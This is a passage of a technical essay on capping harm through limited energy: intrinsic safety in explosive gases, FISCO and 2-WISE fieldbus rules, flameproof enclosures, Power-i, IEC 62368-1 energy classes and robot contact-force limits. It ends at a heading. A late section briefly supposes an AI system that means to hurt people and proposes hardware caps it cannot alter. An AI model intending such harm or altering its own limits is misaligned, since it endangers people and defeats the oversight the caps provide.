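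- Type C is any other cable with several circuits.

Circuits in type A and B cables keep their own levels of protection. For type C, the engineer has to assess what happens when faults join the circuits, and the combination may not be intrinsically safe. The number of sources in a circuit therefore depends partly on a judgement about which cables could be damaged.

### Sources that hold their full voltage

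A barrier with a resistor is a linear source, meaning that its output voltage falls steadily as the current rises. An electronically limited supply can hold its full voltage until it reaches its maximum current, so its graph of voltage against current is rectangular. Both kinds could have a $U_o$ of 28 volts and an $I_o$ of 93 milliamperes, but the linear source delivers at most 0.65 watts, while the rectangular one can deliver 2.6 watts.

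The rectangular source can produce a more dangerous spark than a linear one because the spark can draw high current and high voltage at the same time. For hydrogen, the equipment standard allows certain rectangular supplies only 75 milliamperes at 17.5 volts, whereas the linear barrier may deliver 93 milliamperes at 28 volts.

The power rating $P_o$ reflects some of this difference but does not give the shape of the output curve. To combine a linear source with a rectangular one, the engineer has to draw both curves. If the sources are in parallel, the engineer adds their currents at each voltage. At 14 volts, for example, the linear source supplies about 47 milliamperes and the rectangular one 93, for a total of 140. If the sources are in series, the engineer adds their voltages at each current.

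The engineer then compares the combined curve with the limit curves that IEC 60079-25 provides for groups IIB and IIC. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also has curves for these two groups that can replace a spark test of a power source. Engineers can use the IIB curves as a conservative check for mines, propane and dusts.

### FISCO: fixed limits for a fieldbus

A fieldbus carries power and digital signals to several instruments over one pair of wires. With entity parameters, an engineer would have to recalculate the totals whenever the plant added an instrument or a branch of cable. The Fieldbus Intrinsically Safe Concept (FISCO) avoids this by setting the same limits for every device and cable.

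FISCO grew out of tests at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, which published them in a 1994 report. The tests found that adding ordinary instrument cable made ignition less likely, probably because the cable's capacitance and inductance are spread along its length, which changes the form of the spark. Engineers had assumed that energy stored in a cable would strengthen a spark, according to Eaton's *FISCO Intrinsically Safe Fieldbus System* (2016). Control Global's *FISCO is Fortified Intrinsic Safety* reports that, under the test conditions, engineers could ignore the energy stored in both the cable and the devices.

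This evidence is about particular cables, voltages and currents, and has some theoretical support. FISCO therefore limits the range of cable properties. Eaton thought further work might allow the same relaxation for other intrinsically safe systems.

A FISCO source has a maximum output between 14 and 17.5 volts, and for levels ia and ib it may deliver no more than 380 milliamperes and 5.32 watts. Every device at those levels must accept the highest of these values, so nobody has to compare each device with its source. Rosemount's *Quick Start Guide* (2014) lists those input limits for a transmitter, with internal capacitance and inductance of less than 5 nanofarads and 10 microhenries. Devices must also be passive, feeding back no more than 50 microamperes.

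The fieldbus also needs a terminator at each end to keep its signals clear. A terminator's capacitor can be as large as 2.2 microfarads, which stores about 340 microjoules at 17.5 volts. That energy could easily ignite hydrogen if it were all released at once, but a resistor of at least 90 ohms limits the current to 194 milliamperes. The equipment standard treats the capacitor as having no effect on safety.

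Designers give up some power and flexibility in return. A rectangular FISCO supply for hydrogen may deliver 183 milliamperes at 14 volts, or 2.6 watts, yet every ia or ib device must withstand 5.32 watts. Eaton says most devices need an internal power limiter to keep their surfaces cool enough. In its example, each device draws 20 milliamperes and needs at least 9 volts. Eaton's hydrogen-rated supply can run five devices at the end of a 600-metre cable, and its ethylene-rated supply can run twelve at 300 metres. Eaton considers five or six devices typical, so the power limit may not matter much in practice.

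FISCO also permits only one power source. As Control Global notes, this rules out a second supply that would share the load and keep the bus running if the first failed.

Eaton wrote in 2016 that electronically limited supplies could reach only level ib, but the 2023 edition of the equipment standard also permits electronic current limiting at level ia.

Eaton argues that FISCO may be safer as well as simpler, because it moves the difficult work from installers to manufacturers, whom certification bodies inspect. This is plausible, since installers have no calculations to get wrong, but Eaton sells FISCO power supplies and gives no accident figures.

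### 2-WISE: labelled ports for Ethernet

Ethernet-APL carries data at 10 megabits per second over two wires, 320 times as fast as the fieldbus. Its intrinsically safe version is called 2-WISE (2-wire intrinsically safe Ethernet). IEC TS 60079-47 set out the rules for 2-WISE in 2021, and an amendment in September 2025 added 2-WISE systems to IEC 60079-25. The limits for a powered connection are close to FISCO's.

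| | FISCO, levels ia and ib | Powered 2-WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum source voltage | 14–17.5 V | 14–17.5 V |
| Source current and power | Up to 380 mA and 5.32 W | Up to 380 mA and 5.32 W |
| Capacitance and inductance of each powered device | Up to 5 nF and 10 µH | Up to 5 nF and 10 µH |
| Cable resistance per km | 15–150 ohms | 15–150 ohms |
| Cable inductance per km | 0.4–1 mH | 0.4–1 mH |
| Cable capacitance per km | 45–200 nF | 45–200 nF |
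| Cable length | 1 km in total for IIC, 5 km for IIB; branches up to 60 m | 200 m |
| Devices on one source | Several | One load and up to two auxiliary devices, such as surge protectors |

PROFIBUS's *Installation Drawing* (2022) confirms that users may connect 2-WISE devices that nobody has assessed together. Each port has a label such as "2-WISE power source" or "2-WISE power load", and neither the label nor the certificate has to list the entity parameters. But the designer cannot run several instruments from one port or use a longer powered cable.

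Devices with their own power can instead use communication-only ports, with up to 1,000 metres of cable between them. These ports still put out up to 9 volts and 112.5 milliamperes, so connecting one to a power source port would create a circuit with two sources. Together, they could produce up to 26.5 volts in series or 492.5 milliamperes in parallel. IEC TS 60079-47 forbids this connection, but it also requires communication-only ports to withstand a power source's output so that an accidental connection does not damage them.

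The engineer must still record the temperature ratings, the gas group, the level of protection and the cable's properties. PROFIBUS's *Ethernet APL Installation Drawing* explains how to calculate the capacitance of a screened cable. If both wires are isolated from the screen, the total is the capacitance between the wires plus half the capacitance from a wire to the screen. If one wire is connected to the screen, the full wire-to-screen capacitance is added instead of half. The limit is 200 nanofarads per kilometre, so a cable with 100 between its wires and 120 from wire to screen would pass at 160 if both wires were isolated, but fail at 220 if one were connected to the screen.

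## Limiting energy compared with containing the explosion

The 28-volt barrier in the earlier examples can deliver at most 0.65 watts. A 65-kilowatt pump motor needs 100,000 times as much, so it cannot run on a circuit too weak to ignite gas. Plants therefore protect motors, heaters and most lighting in other ways. The most common alternative for powerful equipment that sparks is the flameproof enclosure, which lets gas explode inside the equipment but stops the explosion from spreading.

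### Five methods compared

The 2026 edition of IEC 60079-0, the general standard for equipment in explosive atmospheres, covers all the methods below, according to the American standards body ANSI. The last column refers to zones 0, 1 and 2. Zone 0, where explosive gas is present most often, calls for at least level ia of intrinsic safety, zone 1 for at least ib, and zone 2 for at least ic.

| Method | What it assumes | What it acts on | One failure that can defeat it | Zones |
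|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic safety (i) | Gas surrounds the circuit, and wires may spark | The source: keeps sparks and surfaces too weak to ignite gas | Someone connects a stronger supply | 0, 1, 2 |
| Flameproof enclosure (d) | Gas gets in and explodes | The path: holds the pressure and cools the escaping gas | A joint is too wide | 1, 2 |
| Pressurization (p) | Parts inside may spark, and gas would leak in if it could | The gas: clean air or nitrogen at slightly higher pressure keeps it out | Pressure falls but the power stays on | 1, 2 |
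| Encapsulation (m) | Parts inside may spark or get hot | The gas: solid resin keeps it away from them | The resin cracks | 0, 1, 2 |
| Increased safety (e) | Gas gets in, but nothing sparks in normal use | The source: secure terminals and better insulation make sparks unlikely | A terminal works loose and arcs | 1, 2 |

The zones also depend on the grade of protection, and only some very small gas sensors use flameproof protection in zone 0.

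Pressurization can protect a large motor or a whole cabinet of ordinary electronics. Operators first flush the cabinet with several times its volume of clean air, because gas may have drifted in while the fan was off. Pressurization is an active safeguard because it relies on a sensor to cut the power or raise an alarm if the pressure drops. Encapsulation has no moving parts, but the resin traps heat and makes repairs impossible, so it mainly suits small components such as valve coils. Increased safety works for terminal boxes and some motors but not for an ordinary switch, which sparks every time it opens. An increased-safety motor also needs a trip that disconnects it before it overheats, which can happen within seconds if it jams.

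### How a flameproof housing works

A flameproof housing does not have to be gas-tight. As the housing warms and cools, air moves in and out through its joints, bringing gas in with it. When a switch inside sparks, the gas may explode.

The housing must first withstand the pressure. A propane explosion in a simple closed box reaches about 8 bar above atmospheric pressure. On a cover 30 centimetres square, this pressure exerts a force of 72,000 newtons, about the weight of seven tonnes. If twelve bolts share the load equally, each must hold 6,000 newtons. If several bolts are loose or missing, the cover can bend outwards and open a gap.

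The housing must also stop the flame. Hot gas rushes out between the metal faces of the joint, which absorb its heat and put out the flame. The burnt gas emerges as a thin jet and mixes with the cold gas outside. If the jet cools faster than chemical reactions can heat it, the gas outside does not ignite. The same balance between heating and cooling determines whether a weak spark dies out.

Containing an explosion is harder in a motor because the shaft has to pass through the enclosure wall and turn freely. The 2007 edition of IEC 60079-1, the flameproof standard, requires at least 0.05 millimetres of clearance around the shaft so that it does not rub. For a large motor in propane with rolling bearings and a joint 25 millimetres long, the hole may be at most 0.6 millimetres wider than the shaft.

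The standard's tests check both requirements. The laboratory ignites gas inside the housing at least three times and records the highest pressure. It then applies 1.5 times that pressure, or four times if the manufacturer will not pressure-test every housing it makes. If the laboratory uses a steady pressure, it holds it for at least ten seconds. Finally, it removes any gaskets, fills both the housing and a surrounding chamber with the same explosive mixture, and ignites the gas inside the housing to see whether the explosion spreads.

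A housing with two connected compartments can produce much higher pressures, because an explosion in one compresses the unburnt gas in the other before the flame arrives. Explosion pressure is roughly proportional to the starting pressure, so gas compressed to twice atmospheric pressure produces about twice the explosion pressure. Engineers call this pressure piling, and where it may occur, the standard requires at least five explosions with each test gas.

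### The maximum experimental safe gap

The maximum experimental safe gap of a gas is the widest gap, in a joint 25 millimetres long from inside to outside, that stops every explosion in ten tests under standard conditions. Spitzer, Riesner and colleagues (2023), in *A New Ignition Source for the Determination of Safety Characteristics of Gases*, measured it with a modern ignition transformer, and every result was within 0.02 millimetres of the database value. The table compares both sets of values with the widest gap that the 2007 standard permits in a flat, flanged joint of the same length, on a housing of more than 2 litres.

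| Gas | Safe gap | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | 1.14 mm | 0.50 mm |
| Propane | 0.90–0.91 mm | 0.40 mm |
| Ethylene | 0.63–0.65 mm | 0.20 mm |
| Hydrogen | 0.29 mm | 0.04 mm |

The gases rank in the same order by the narrowest gap their flames can pass through as they do by minimum ignition energy. Hydrogen ignites from the weakest spark, and its flame passes through the narrowest gap.

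If no explosion gets through in ten tests, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance is below about 26 per cent per explosion. The permitted gaps are therefore much narrower than the safe gaps. The test on the finished housing can add a further margin by using a mixture whose explosions pass through narrower gaps than those of the gas the housing is meant for. For example, a document from IECEx, the international certification system for this equipment, describes testing propane equipment with 55 per cent hydrogen in air. That mixture has a safe gap of 0.65 millimetres, against 0.92 for propane, so the margin is 1.42. For ethylene equipment the margin is 1.85.

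The hydrogen limit is less than half the thickness of a sheet of office paper. In the late 1950s, British rules did not allow flameproof equipment in hydrogen. *Flameproof Information* explains that manufacturers could not make joints that tight. The 2007 standard allows flameproof equipment in hydrogen.

### Power, live work and damaged joints

The electrical power inside a flameproof housing has little effect on whether its joints stop a flame. Manufacturers can therefore build flameproof motors of hundreds of kilowatts, as long as the outside does not get too hot. By contrast, *A safety switch prevents a big bang* (2010), a press release from the German metrology institute PTB, puts the usual maximum for intrinsic safety at about 2 watts. Some supplies exceed that, including FISCO fieldbus supplies at up to 5.32 watts, but none provides enough power to run a pump.

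Intrinsic safety sets a low power limit because the wires that power an instrument can also feed a spark if they break. Keeping every such spark harmless restricts what the instrument can do. Two watts is plenty for a pressure transmitter but not enough for a floodlight. Containing the explosion avoids this restriction, but safety then depends on the condition of every joint in the enclosure.

Those joints are easy to spoil. *Flameproof Information* warns that a small foreign body or unevenly tightened screws can create a risk, and recommends checking the gap with a feeler gauge whenever someone closes the housing. IEC 60079-1 forbids paint on the joint faces, and a rubber gasket usually does not count as part of the flame path. Damage may go unnoticed because a motor runs just as well with a scratched flange. In an intrinsically safe circuit, by contrast, broken or short-circuited wires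 are harmless, and many faults are noticeable because they stop the signal.

Opening a flameproof housing for maintenance removes its protection, so staff must disconnect the power first. But they can adjust, repair or replace intrinsically safe equipment while it is live if their test instruments are also intrinsically safe or they have checked that there is no gas.

Neither method works in every atmosphere. The IEC calls for additional testing of both when the pressure or oxygen level is outside the standard range. Extra oxygen, for example, lets a weaker spark ignite the gas and lets a flame pass through a narrower gap.

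### Cutting off a spark before it ignites the gas

PTB and several manufacturers tried to avoid the trade-off by limiting how long a spark lasts instead of how much power the circuit carries. Their method, Power-i, is also sold as DART (Dynamic Arc Recognition and Termination). The supply delivers far more power than the usual limit until it detects a spark forming, then cuts the current within microseconds.

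*Intrinsic Safety without Power Limits* (Powder & Bulk Solids, 2012), written by a product manager at Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes these supplies, describes what happens when a wire breaks. Within a microsecond, the voltage across the gap jumps from zero to about 10 volts, and the current drops abruptly. For the next 1 to 5 microseconds, the spark has too little energy to ignite the gas. If nothing stops it, the spark could last up to 2 milliseconds, drawing energy from the supply, the cable and the load.

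The supply reacts to the sudden change in current in about 1.4 microseconds. But the signal has to travel from the break to the supply, and the effect of the cut has to travel back, at about 160,000 kilometres a second. If the supply is a distance $d$ from the break and the signal travels at speed $v$, the spark lasts

$$t = 1.4\ \text{microseconds} + \frac{2d}{v}$$

This is 2.7 microseconds for 100 metres of cable and 13.9 microseconds for a kilometre. The table combines these times with the manufacturer's power levels. The energy estimates assume the spark stays at 10 volts and carries the full current.

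| Supply | Cable length | Power | Estimated spark energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 V | 100 m | 50 W | 27 µJ |
| 24 V | 100 m | 22 W | 24 µJ |
| 50 V | 1,000 m | 8 W | 22 µJ |
| 24 V, for a fieldbus | 1,000 m | 8 W | 46 µJ |

These figures are rough because they leave out the energy stored in the cable and, on the longer cables, the changes in voltage and current after the spark's first phase. They still show why a longer cable allows much less power. They are also close to the 40 microjoules at which a coil's spark ignites hydrogen in the standard test, whereas a 10-volt, 1-ampere spark lasting a full millisecond would release 10,000 microjoules.

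*Eigensichere „Power-i“-Technologie international auf dem Vormarsch* (Gerlach and Johannsmeyer, 2015) describes a more modest design, a solenoid valve that uses up to 20 watts at the end of 400 metres of cable. *Dart cranks up intrinsically safe power* (Hennecke) reports that PTB certified the fieldbus version for hydrogen in zone 1.

IEC published rules for the method in 2015 as IEC TS 60079-39, a technical specification. IEC uses this type of document when a subject is still developing or a full standard lacks enough support. The specification applies only up to 40 volts, or 32 volts for hydrogen at level ib, so it does not cover the 50-volt supply on which the 50-watt figure is based. It also excludes level ia and any circuit under software control.

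Under the specification, the supply must detect both the sudden rise in current when wires touch and the sudden fall when they part. Within 20 microseconds of the signal arriving, it must reduce its current to no more than 75 per cent of what an ordinary intrinsically safe supply could deliver at that voltage. In full shutdown, the limit is 50 per cent.

Other equipment on the cable must not mask the change in current that a spark causes. A large capacitor, for instance, could smooth out the change before it reached the supply. Each field device therefore needs a circuit that separates its load from the cable, and engineers have to check how much every device and length of cable weakens the signal. A supply that holds its current constant could also fail to detect a spark, so the specification requires that this regulation not block detection while the output is above the ordinary limits.

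### Does Power-i still count as a cap?

Gerlach and Johannsmeyer regard Power-i as an extended form of intrinsic safety. Gas ignites because of the energy delivered to the spark, and Power-i limits that energy by limiting how long the spark lasts. The detector responds to the spark itself, so nobody has to predict why a wire might break. The detectors, logic and switch must meet the usual rules on faults, and tests must include the faults that most slow or weaken detection.

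Ordinary intrinsic safety isn't purely passive either. A barrier relies on its fuse blowing in time, and even level ia now permits electronic current limiting, which takes a moment to respond. On this view, Power-i differs from accepted practice only in degree.

The argument against Power-i is that dangerous power is always present on the cable. A resistor limits current by being in the circuit, but Power-i has to detect a spark and switch off in time, which makes it an active safeguard. Gerlach, who led the PTB project, called the principle an "emergency shutdown" in the 2010 press release. A failed detector might not affect normal operation, so the fault could stay hidden until a wire broke. A longer cable or an unsuitable device could also delay or weaken the signal without any component failing.

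The case against seems stronger if a cap must hold without anything having to act. Power-i limits spark energy no matter what breaks the wire, but some faults in the supply could defeat that limit. In the 50-volt supply, a switch stuck closed could raise the spark energy from about 27 microjoules to thousands. At level ib, one countable fault should not cause this, but two might. That may be a reasonable risk for a lamp or a valve in zone 1, especially if the alternative is a flameproof box that someone has to bolt shut correctly after every repair.

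## Energy classes for electronic products in IEC 62368-1

IEC 62368-1, the international safety standard for computers, televisions, phones and similar equipment, sorts the energy sources in a product into three classes by the harm they could do to a person. It requires no protection against the weakest class and increasing protection against the other two. For example, it permits a laptop charger that draws enough power from the mains to kill someone, with only a few millimetres of insulation between that power and the user's hand.

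### Source, transfer and body part

The standard applies hazard-based safety engineering, which explains injury much as Gibson and Haddon did. An injury requires an energy source strong enough to cause it, a transfer of that energy, and a body part that receives it. *HBSE's Three Block Models* (Chen, 2010) draws these as three blocks in a row. In the matching model for safety, a safeguard such as insulation replaces the transfer block. The designer can also make the source too weak to hurt anyone. For electrical fires, the last block is a fuel, such as a plastic case, instead of a body part.

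The explanatory report IEC TR 62368-2, published in Britain as BSI's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025), ranks these options. Limiting all energy to class 1, which the report equates with inherently safe design, comes first. Safeguards built into the equipment come next, followed by those in the building's installation and those a person wears. Behaviour and instructions come last. The report bases this order on a general guide to safety standards, which warns that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated".

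### What the older standards did

Two older standards covered most of this equipment: IEC 60065 for audio and video, which dates from 1952, and IEC 60950 for information technology. Nute (2012), in *Introduction to IEC 62368-1*, calls such standards "incident-based" because, after an accident, a committee prescribed a construction that would have prevented it. According to Le Fevre (2019), in *Do We Really Need a New Safety Standard?*, this approach worked well while products stayed much the same, but not when they changed quickly.

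By the late 1990s people were connecting computers to televisions and loudspeakers and using them all over the house. Ecma International's *ECMA-287* (2002) adds that users and bystanders were getting younger. Nute had helped develop hazard-based safety engineering at Hewlett-Packard, and the American testing company UL later taught Hewlett-Packard's course on it under licence. Nute then joined the Ecma committee that turned the method into the standard ECMA-287, first published in 1999. The IEC merged its two committees for the older standards in 2001, and the new committee based IEC 62368-1, which appeared in 2010, on ECMA-287. Europe and the United States set 20 December 2020 as the date for replacing the older standards.

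The standard changed the method more than the products, though Le Fevre, who works for a maker of power supplies, calls the result "completely new". According to the 2025 report, the IEC did not intend to change the existing safety philosophy significantly, and the standard still prescribes many details, such as the width of air gaps. New technology also still requires revisions. Le Fevre describes a server power supply immersed in a cooling liquid that forms part of the insulation. The three-block model easily covers this design, but the committee still added requirements for insulating liquids in 2018.

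### Three classes and their limits

Nute summarises the classes by their effects.

| Class | Effect on a person | Effect on combustible material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May be noticeable, but not painful or likely to injure | Unlikely to ignite it |
| 2 | May be painful, but unlikely to injure | May ignite it, with limited growth and spread of fire |
| 3 | Can injure | Likely to ignite it, with rapid growth and spread of fire |

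The letters before the class number show the kind of source: ES for electric shock, PS for power that could start a fire, TS for heat, MS for mechanical energy and RS for radiation. The next table gives Nute's simplified version of the basic limits, the standard's direct-current limits and the times at which testers measure power.

| Source | Class 1, up to | Class 2, up to | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
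| ES, alternating current at mains frequency | 30 V or 0.5 mA | 50 V or 5 mA | Above both class 2 limits |
| ES, direct current | 60 V or 2 mA | 120 V or 25 mA | Above both class 2 limits |
| PS | 15 W after 3 seconds | 100 W after 5 seconds | Above 100 W |
| TS, surface held in the hand | 48°C | 58°C | Above 58°C |
| MS, mass of equipment | 7 kg | 25 kg | Above 25 kg |

The "or" in the first two rows means that a source has to meet only one of the two limits. A shock depends on the current through the body, which stays small if the source either has a low voltage or can supply only a small current. Electronic Design's *Emerging Safety Standard* explains that ES1 combines two categories from the older standards, one for safe voltages and one for safe currents.

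The body also tolerates more current at high frequencies. In one of Nute's examples, a source supplies 15 milliamperes at 600 volts and 35 kilohertz. Nute's formula for this frequency range multiplies 0.5 milliamperes by the frequency in kilohertz, which gives a class 1 limit of 17.5 milliamperes. The source is therefore ES1 despite its 600 volts.

The power limits apply after a delay because plastic takes time to heat up. A circuit that delivers 60 watts for two seconds and then drops to 10 watts is still PS1.

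The temperature limit for a surface depends on its material and on how long people touch it. Metal passes heat to the skin faster than plastic, so a plastic surface is allowed to be hotter. The rules deal only with heat conducted through contact, but according to BSI they also cover hot air and radiated heat, because the surface itself is always hotter.

The standard sorts moving parts by type instead of setting a single energy limit, with separate curves for plastic fan blades and blades of other materials. Its radiation category includes lasers, lamps, X-rays and sound. The limits for lamps come from a specialised standard, IEC 62471, which has a separate limit for each kind of harm. For personal music players, one option is to add up the sound dose over time, which lets a user listen loudly for a short while.

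### A laptop charger, source by source

Consider an invented charger that takes in 230 volts and puts out 3.25 amperes at 20 volts of direct current, or 65 watts.

| Part | Hazard | Measured value | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains circuits | Shock | 230 V and far more than 5 mA | ES3 |
| Mains circuits | Fire | Over 100 W | PS3 |
| Output | Shock | 20 V | ES1 |
| Output | Fire | 65 W in use, 90 W with the worst single fault | PS2 |
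| Plastic case | Burn | 45°C | TS1 |
| Whole charger | Falling on someone | 0.3 kg | MS1 |

The output's ES1 rating needs a further check. Many chargers have a small capacitor between the mains side and the output to reduce radio interference, and a little alternating current leaks through it. For a capacitor of 2.2 nanofarads on a 50-hertz supply, the current is at most

$$I = 2\pi f C U = 2\pi \times 50 \times 2.2\times10^{-9} \times 230 = 0.16 \text{ milliamperes}$$

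Someone who touches a metal laptop may feel the leakage current as a faint tingle. The alternating voltage between the output and earth can exceed 30 volts, but the current stays below 0.5 milliamperes, so the output is still ES1. A 10-nanofarad capacitor would suppress more interference but leak 0.72 milliamperes, which could make the output ES2.

The plug can also give a shock after someone pulls it out. A 0.33-microfarad capacitor across the mains input may still hold 17 millijoules at 325 volts, the peak supply voltage. With a 1-megohm resistor across it, the voltage falls to 60 volts in about 0.6 seconds. The 2025 report has an annex on measuring such discharges, which is difficult because the probe also drains the capacitor.

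### Safeguards for three kinds of people

ÚNMS SR's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2024), the Slovak edition of the standard's 2023 text, distinguishes three kinds of people. An instructed person has learned from a skilled person to recognise and avoid painful energy sources, or works under a skilled person's supervision. A skilled person has the training or experience to recognise class 3 sources as well. Everyone else, including children and bystanders, is an ordinary person.

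| Person | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Basic safeguard | Basic and supplementary safeguards, or a reinforced one |
| Instructed | None | Precautions learned in training | Basic and supplementary safeguards, or a reinforced one |
| Skilled | None | The person's own skill | The person's own skill |

A basic safeguard works in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as blocked ventilation. A supplementary safeguard protects people if the basic one fails. A reinforced safeguard provides both kinds of protection and must keep working after a single fault.

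The charger's 20-volt output needs no safeguard of its own against shock, but the mains circuits need either two safeguards or one reinforced safeguard. Nute shows both solutions in power supplies. One supply has reinforced insulation between the mains and every part a user can touch. The other has basic insulation inside an earthed steel case. If that insulation fails, the earth connection keeps the case at a low voltage while the fault current blows a fuse.

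An instructed person needs the same protection from the mains circuits as an ordinary person. Training makes a difference only for class 2 sources, such as the telephone line in Nute's example of a fax machine. An ordinary person needs a cover over the line's bare contacts, but an instructed person may work near them with care.

A skilled technician may open the charger and rely on skill to avoid the live parts, but may still touch a hot component and involuntarily jerk a hand into a mains conductor. BSI explains that the standard can require a safeguard solely to prevent such contact during servicing.

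Fire safeguards do not depend on who is using the charger. For the PS3 mains circuits, Nute lists flame-retardant materials and an enclosure that contains a fire. For the PS2 output, the manufacturer can test single faults to show that nothing ignites, or keep combustible material away from parts that might start a fire. A place where an arc could form counts as such a part only if the voltage exceeds 50 volts and the peak voltage multiplied by the current exceeds 15. The output's voltage is too low to meet the first condition. The mains side, with a peak of 325 volts, meets the second at about 0.05 amperes.

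### How this differs from intrinsic safety

An intrinsically safe instrument contains little energy that could reach a spark in the gas, whereas a charger holds dangerous energy a few millimetres from the user's hand. The class 1 limit applies to the parts that people can touch, and those parts stay within it only because the safeguards inside the charger work.

The two standards also assume different faults. In normal use and under foreseeable misuse, an ordinary person should not be exposed to a source that can cause pain. After a single fault, ÚNMS SR's text allows exposure to a source that can cause pain but not injury. An intrinsically safe circuit at level ia has to survive two countable faults. In a steel-cased charger, the earth wire could break unnoticed because the charger would still work. If the basic insulation failed later, the case could carry mains voltage. Assuming one fault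 seems reasonable for a household product, but it supports a much weaker claim than that the product will stay safe whatever fails.

The thresholds in IEC 62368-1 differ from those for intrinsic safety because they depend on what the energy could injure or ignite. A spark from the charger's output would not count as a fire risk under IEC 62368-1, but it could ignite hydrogen, because 3.25 amperes at 20 volts is well above the intrinsic safety limit. A plant can keep equipment certified for propane out of areas that contain hydrogen, but a charger's manufacturer cannot control who handles the charger.

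### Injuries that the classes miss

Nute stresses that the body's susceptibility "does not vary with products", but it does vary between people. At 30 volts, the class 1 limit for alternating current, the current stays below 0.5 milliamperes only if the body's resistance is above 60,000 ohms. A dry fingertip touching lightly may provide that much resistance, but a wet hand gripping a large metal part may provide only a few thousand ohms, and the current could then be ten times the limit or more. The standard partly addresses this by halving the class 1 limits for exposed bare parts of outdoor equipment. It also has a separate test probe for checking what a child's finger could reach.

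The list of energy types is fixed in advance. According to UL (2014), each type has its own clause and three classes. In the 2023 edition, however, the clause on hazardous substances has no classes and calls for reduced exposure, protective equipment and instructions. A general clause requires an equivalent level of safety for constructions that the standard does not specifically cover. This allows new designs, but an engineer still has to recognise a new kind of harm before providing a safeguard against it.

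A coin battery can meet every limit and still kill. A typical 3-volt lithium cell is at a twentieth of the ES1 voltage limit for direct current, cannot supply 15 watts and weighs about 3 grams. But if a child swallows one and it lodges in the gullet, its current produces a strong alkali in the moist tissue, which can cause severe burns within two hours. The shock limits assume contact with the skin, and the battery's voltage is more than enough to drive this reaction.

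The standard covers coin batteries in a separate clause that requires a warning, a suitable construction and tests. For example, opening the battery compartment should require a tool or two simultaneous movements, to keep children out. This clause is close to the older incident-based approach, in which standards prescribed a construction in response to a known accident. That approach was probably unavoidable here, because a battery too weak to burn the esophagus would also be too weak to power most of the devices that use one.

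The standard also does not cover hazards that a product causes by controlling other equipment. BSI explains that the scope includes computers that can control safety systems, so covering these hazards would require rules for software. A laptop can therefore meet every limit in IEC 62368-1 and still send a dangerous command to a machine. The report refers designers to IEC 61508 for such hazards.

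## AI systems whose harm must pass through something countable

A laptop that controls a robot arm can bruise or crush someone only through the force of the arm. A cap on that force would protect people from a programming error, a hacker or an AI system that meant to hit them. Some of the harm that software does with money and personal data also passes through a quantity that engineers can count and limit.

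### Five conditions for a cap

A cap protects people to the extent that five conditions hold. The table lists each condition and shows how it applies to the spark limit of an intrinsically safe circuit.

| Condition | What it requires | Spark energy in a gas |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Every route to the harm passes through the quantity | Holds for sparks from the circuit, but not for hot surfaces or a miner's match |
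| Threshold | Someone has measured a safe level | Spark tests, with some scatter near the limit |
| Direction | More of the quantity is never safer | Holds |
| Enforcement | The limited system cannot alter the parts that enforce the limit | Resistors, diodes and fuses; programs don't count at level ia |
| Addition | A rule gives the total from several sources | Currents add in parallel, voltages in series |

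### Robots that touch people

Factories traditionally kept robots behind fences. In 2016 the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits for robots that may touch people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, kept those limits. The forces and stiffnesses below come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide by DGUV, Germany's accident insurers. For comparison, 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms.

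| Body part | Limit when squeezed | Limit for a brief impact | Stiffness | Energy at the impact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 1.6 J |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.5 J |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 1.3 J |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 1.9 J |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 75 N/mm | 0.03 J, at 65 N |

The last column treats flesh as a spring, which stores an energy of $F^2/2k$ when a force $F$ compresses it and its stiffness is $k$. Zanella and colleagues convert this energy into a speed limit. When a robot hits a forearm, the forearm recoils, and at the moment of greatest compression both move at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by that moment has gone into the flesh, so the highest safe speed $v$ satisfies

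$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

where $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose a robot has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 2-kilogram load. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the moving mass plus the load, or 12 kilograms, and gives the forearm 2 kilograms. The robot may then hit a free forearm at up to 1.2 metres per second. If a bench behind the forearm stops it from recoiling, the lower squeezing limit applies and the flesh has to absorb all the energy, so the highest safe speed falls to 0.23 metres per second.

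The evidence for these thresholds is uneven. The specification also limits pressure, based on tests in which 100 volunteers reported when increasing pressure began to hurt. DGUV explains that each pressure limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the recorded pain thresholds were at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent even minor injuries. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, call the limits preliminary and say that nobody had verified them on people. That criticism applies to the forces and stiffnesses, but apparently not to the pressures. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF had by then calculated replacements from tests on more than 100 people.

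Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A tool that presses on the back of a hand with 140 newtons over 1 square centimetre stays within the limit of about 200 newtons per square centimetre. If the same force acts through an edge of 0.2 square centimetres, the pressure is 700 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the limit. A limit on total energy has the same weakness, because a needle and a foam ball can deliver equal energy but do very different amounts of damage. ISO's draft report *Safety of machinery* therefore limits energy per unit of area, to 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the gentlest class of impact.

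The tool a robot holds can be more dangerous than its arm. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. The pressure limit should rule out an exposed blade, but a robot holding a soldering iron could burn someone with hardly any force or pressure. The 2025 standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and refers instead to collaborative applications, because safety depends on the whole task, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

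### Limits in the settings and limits in the motor

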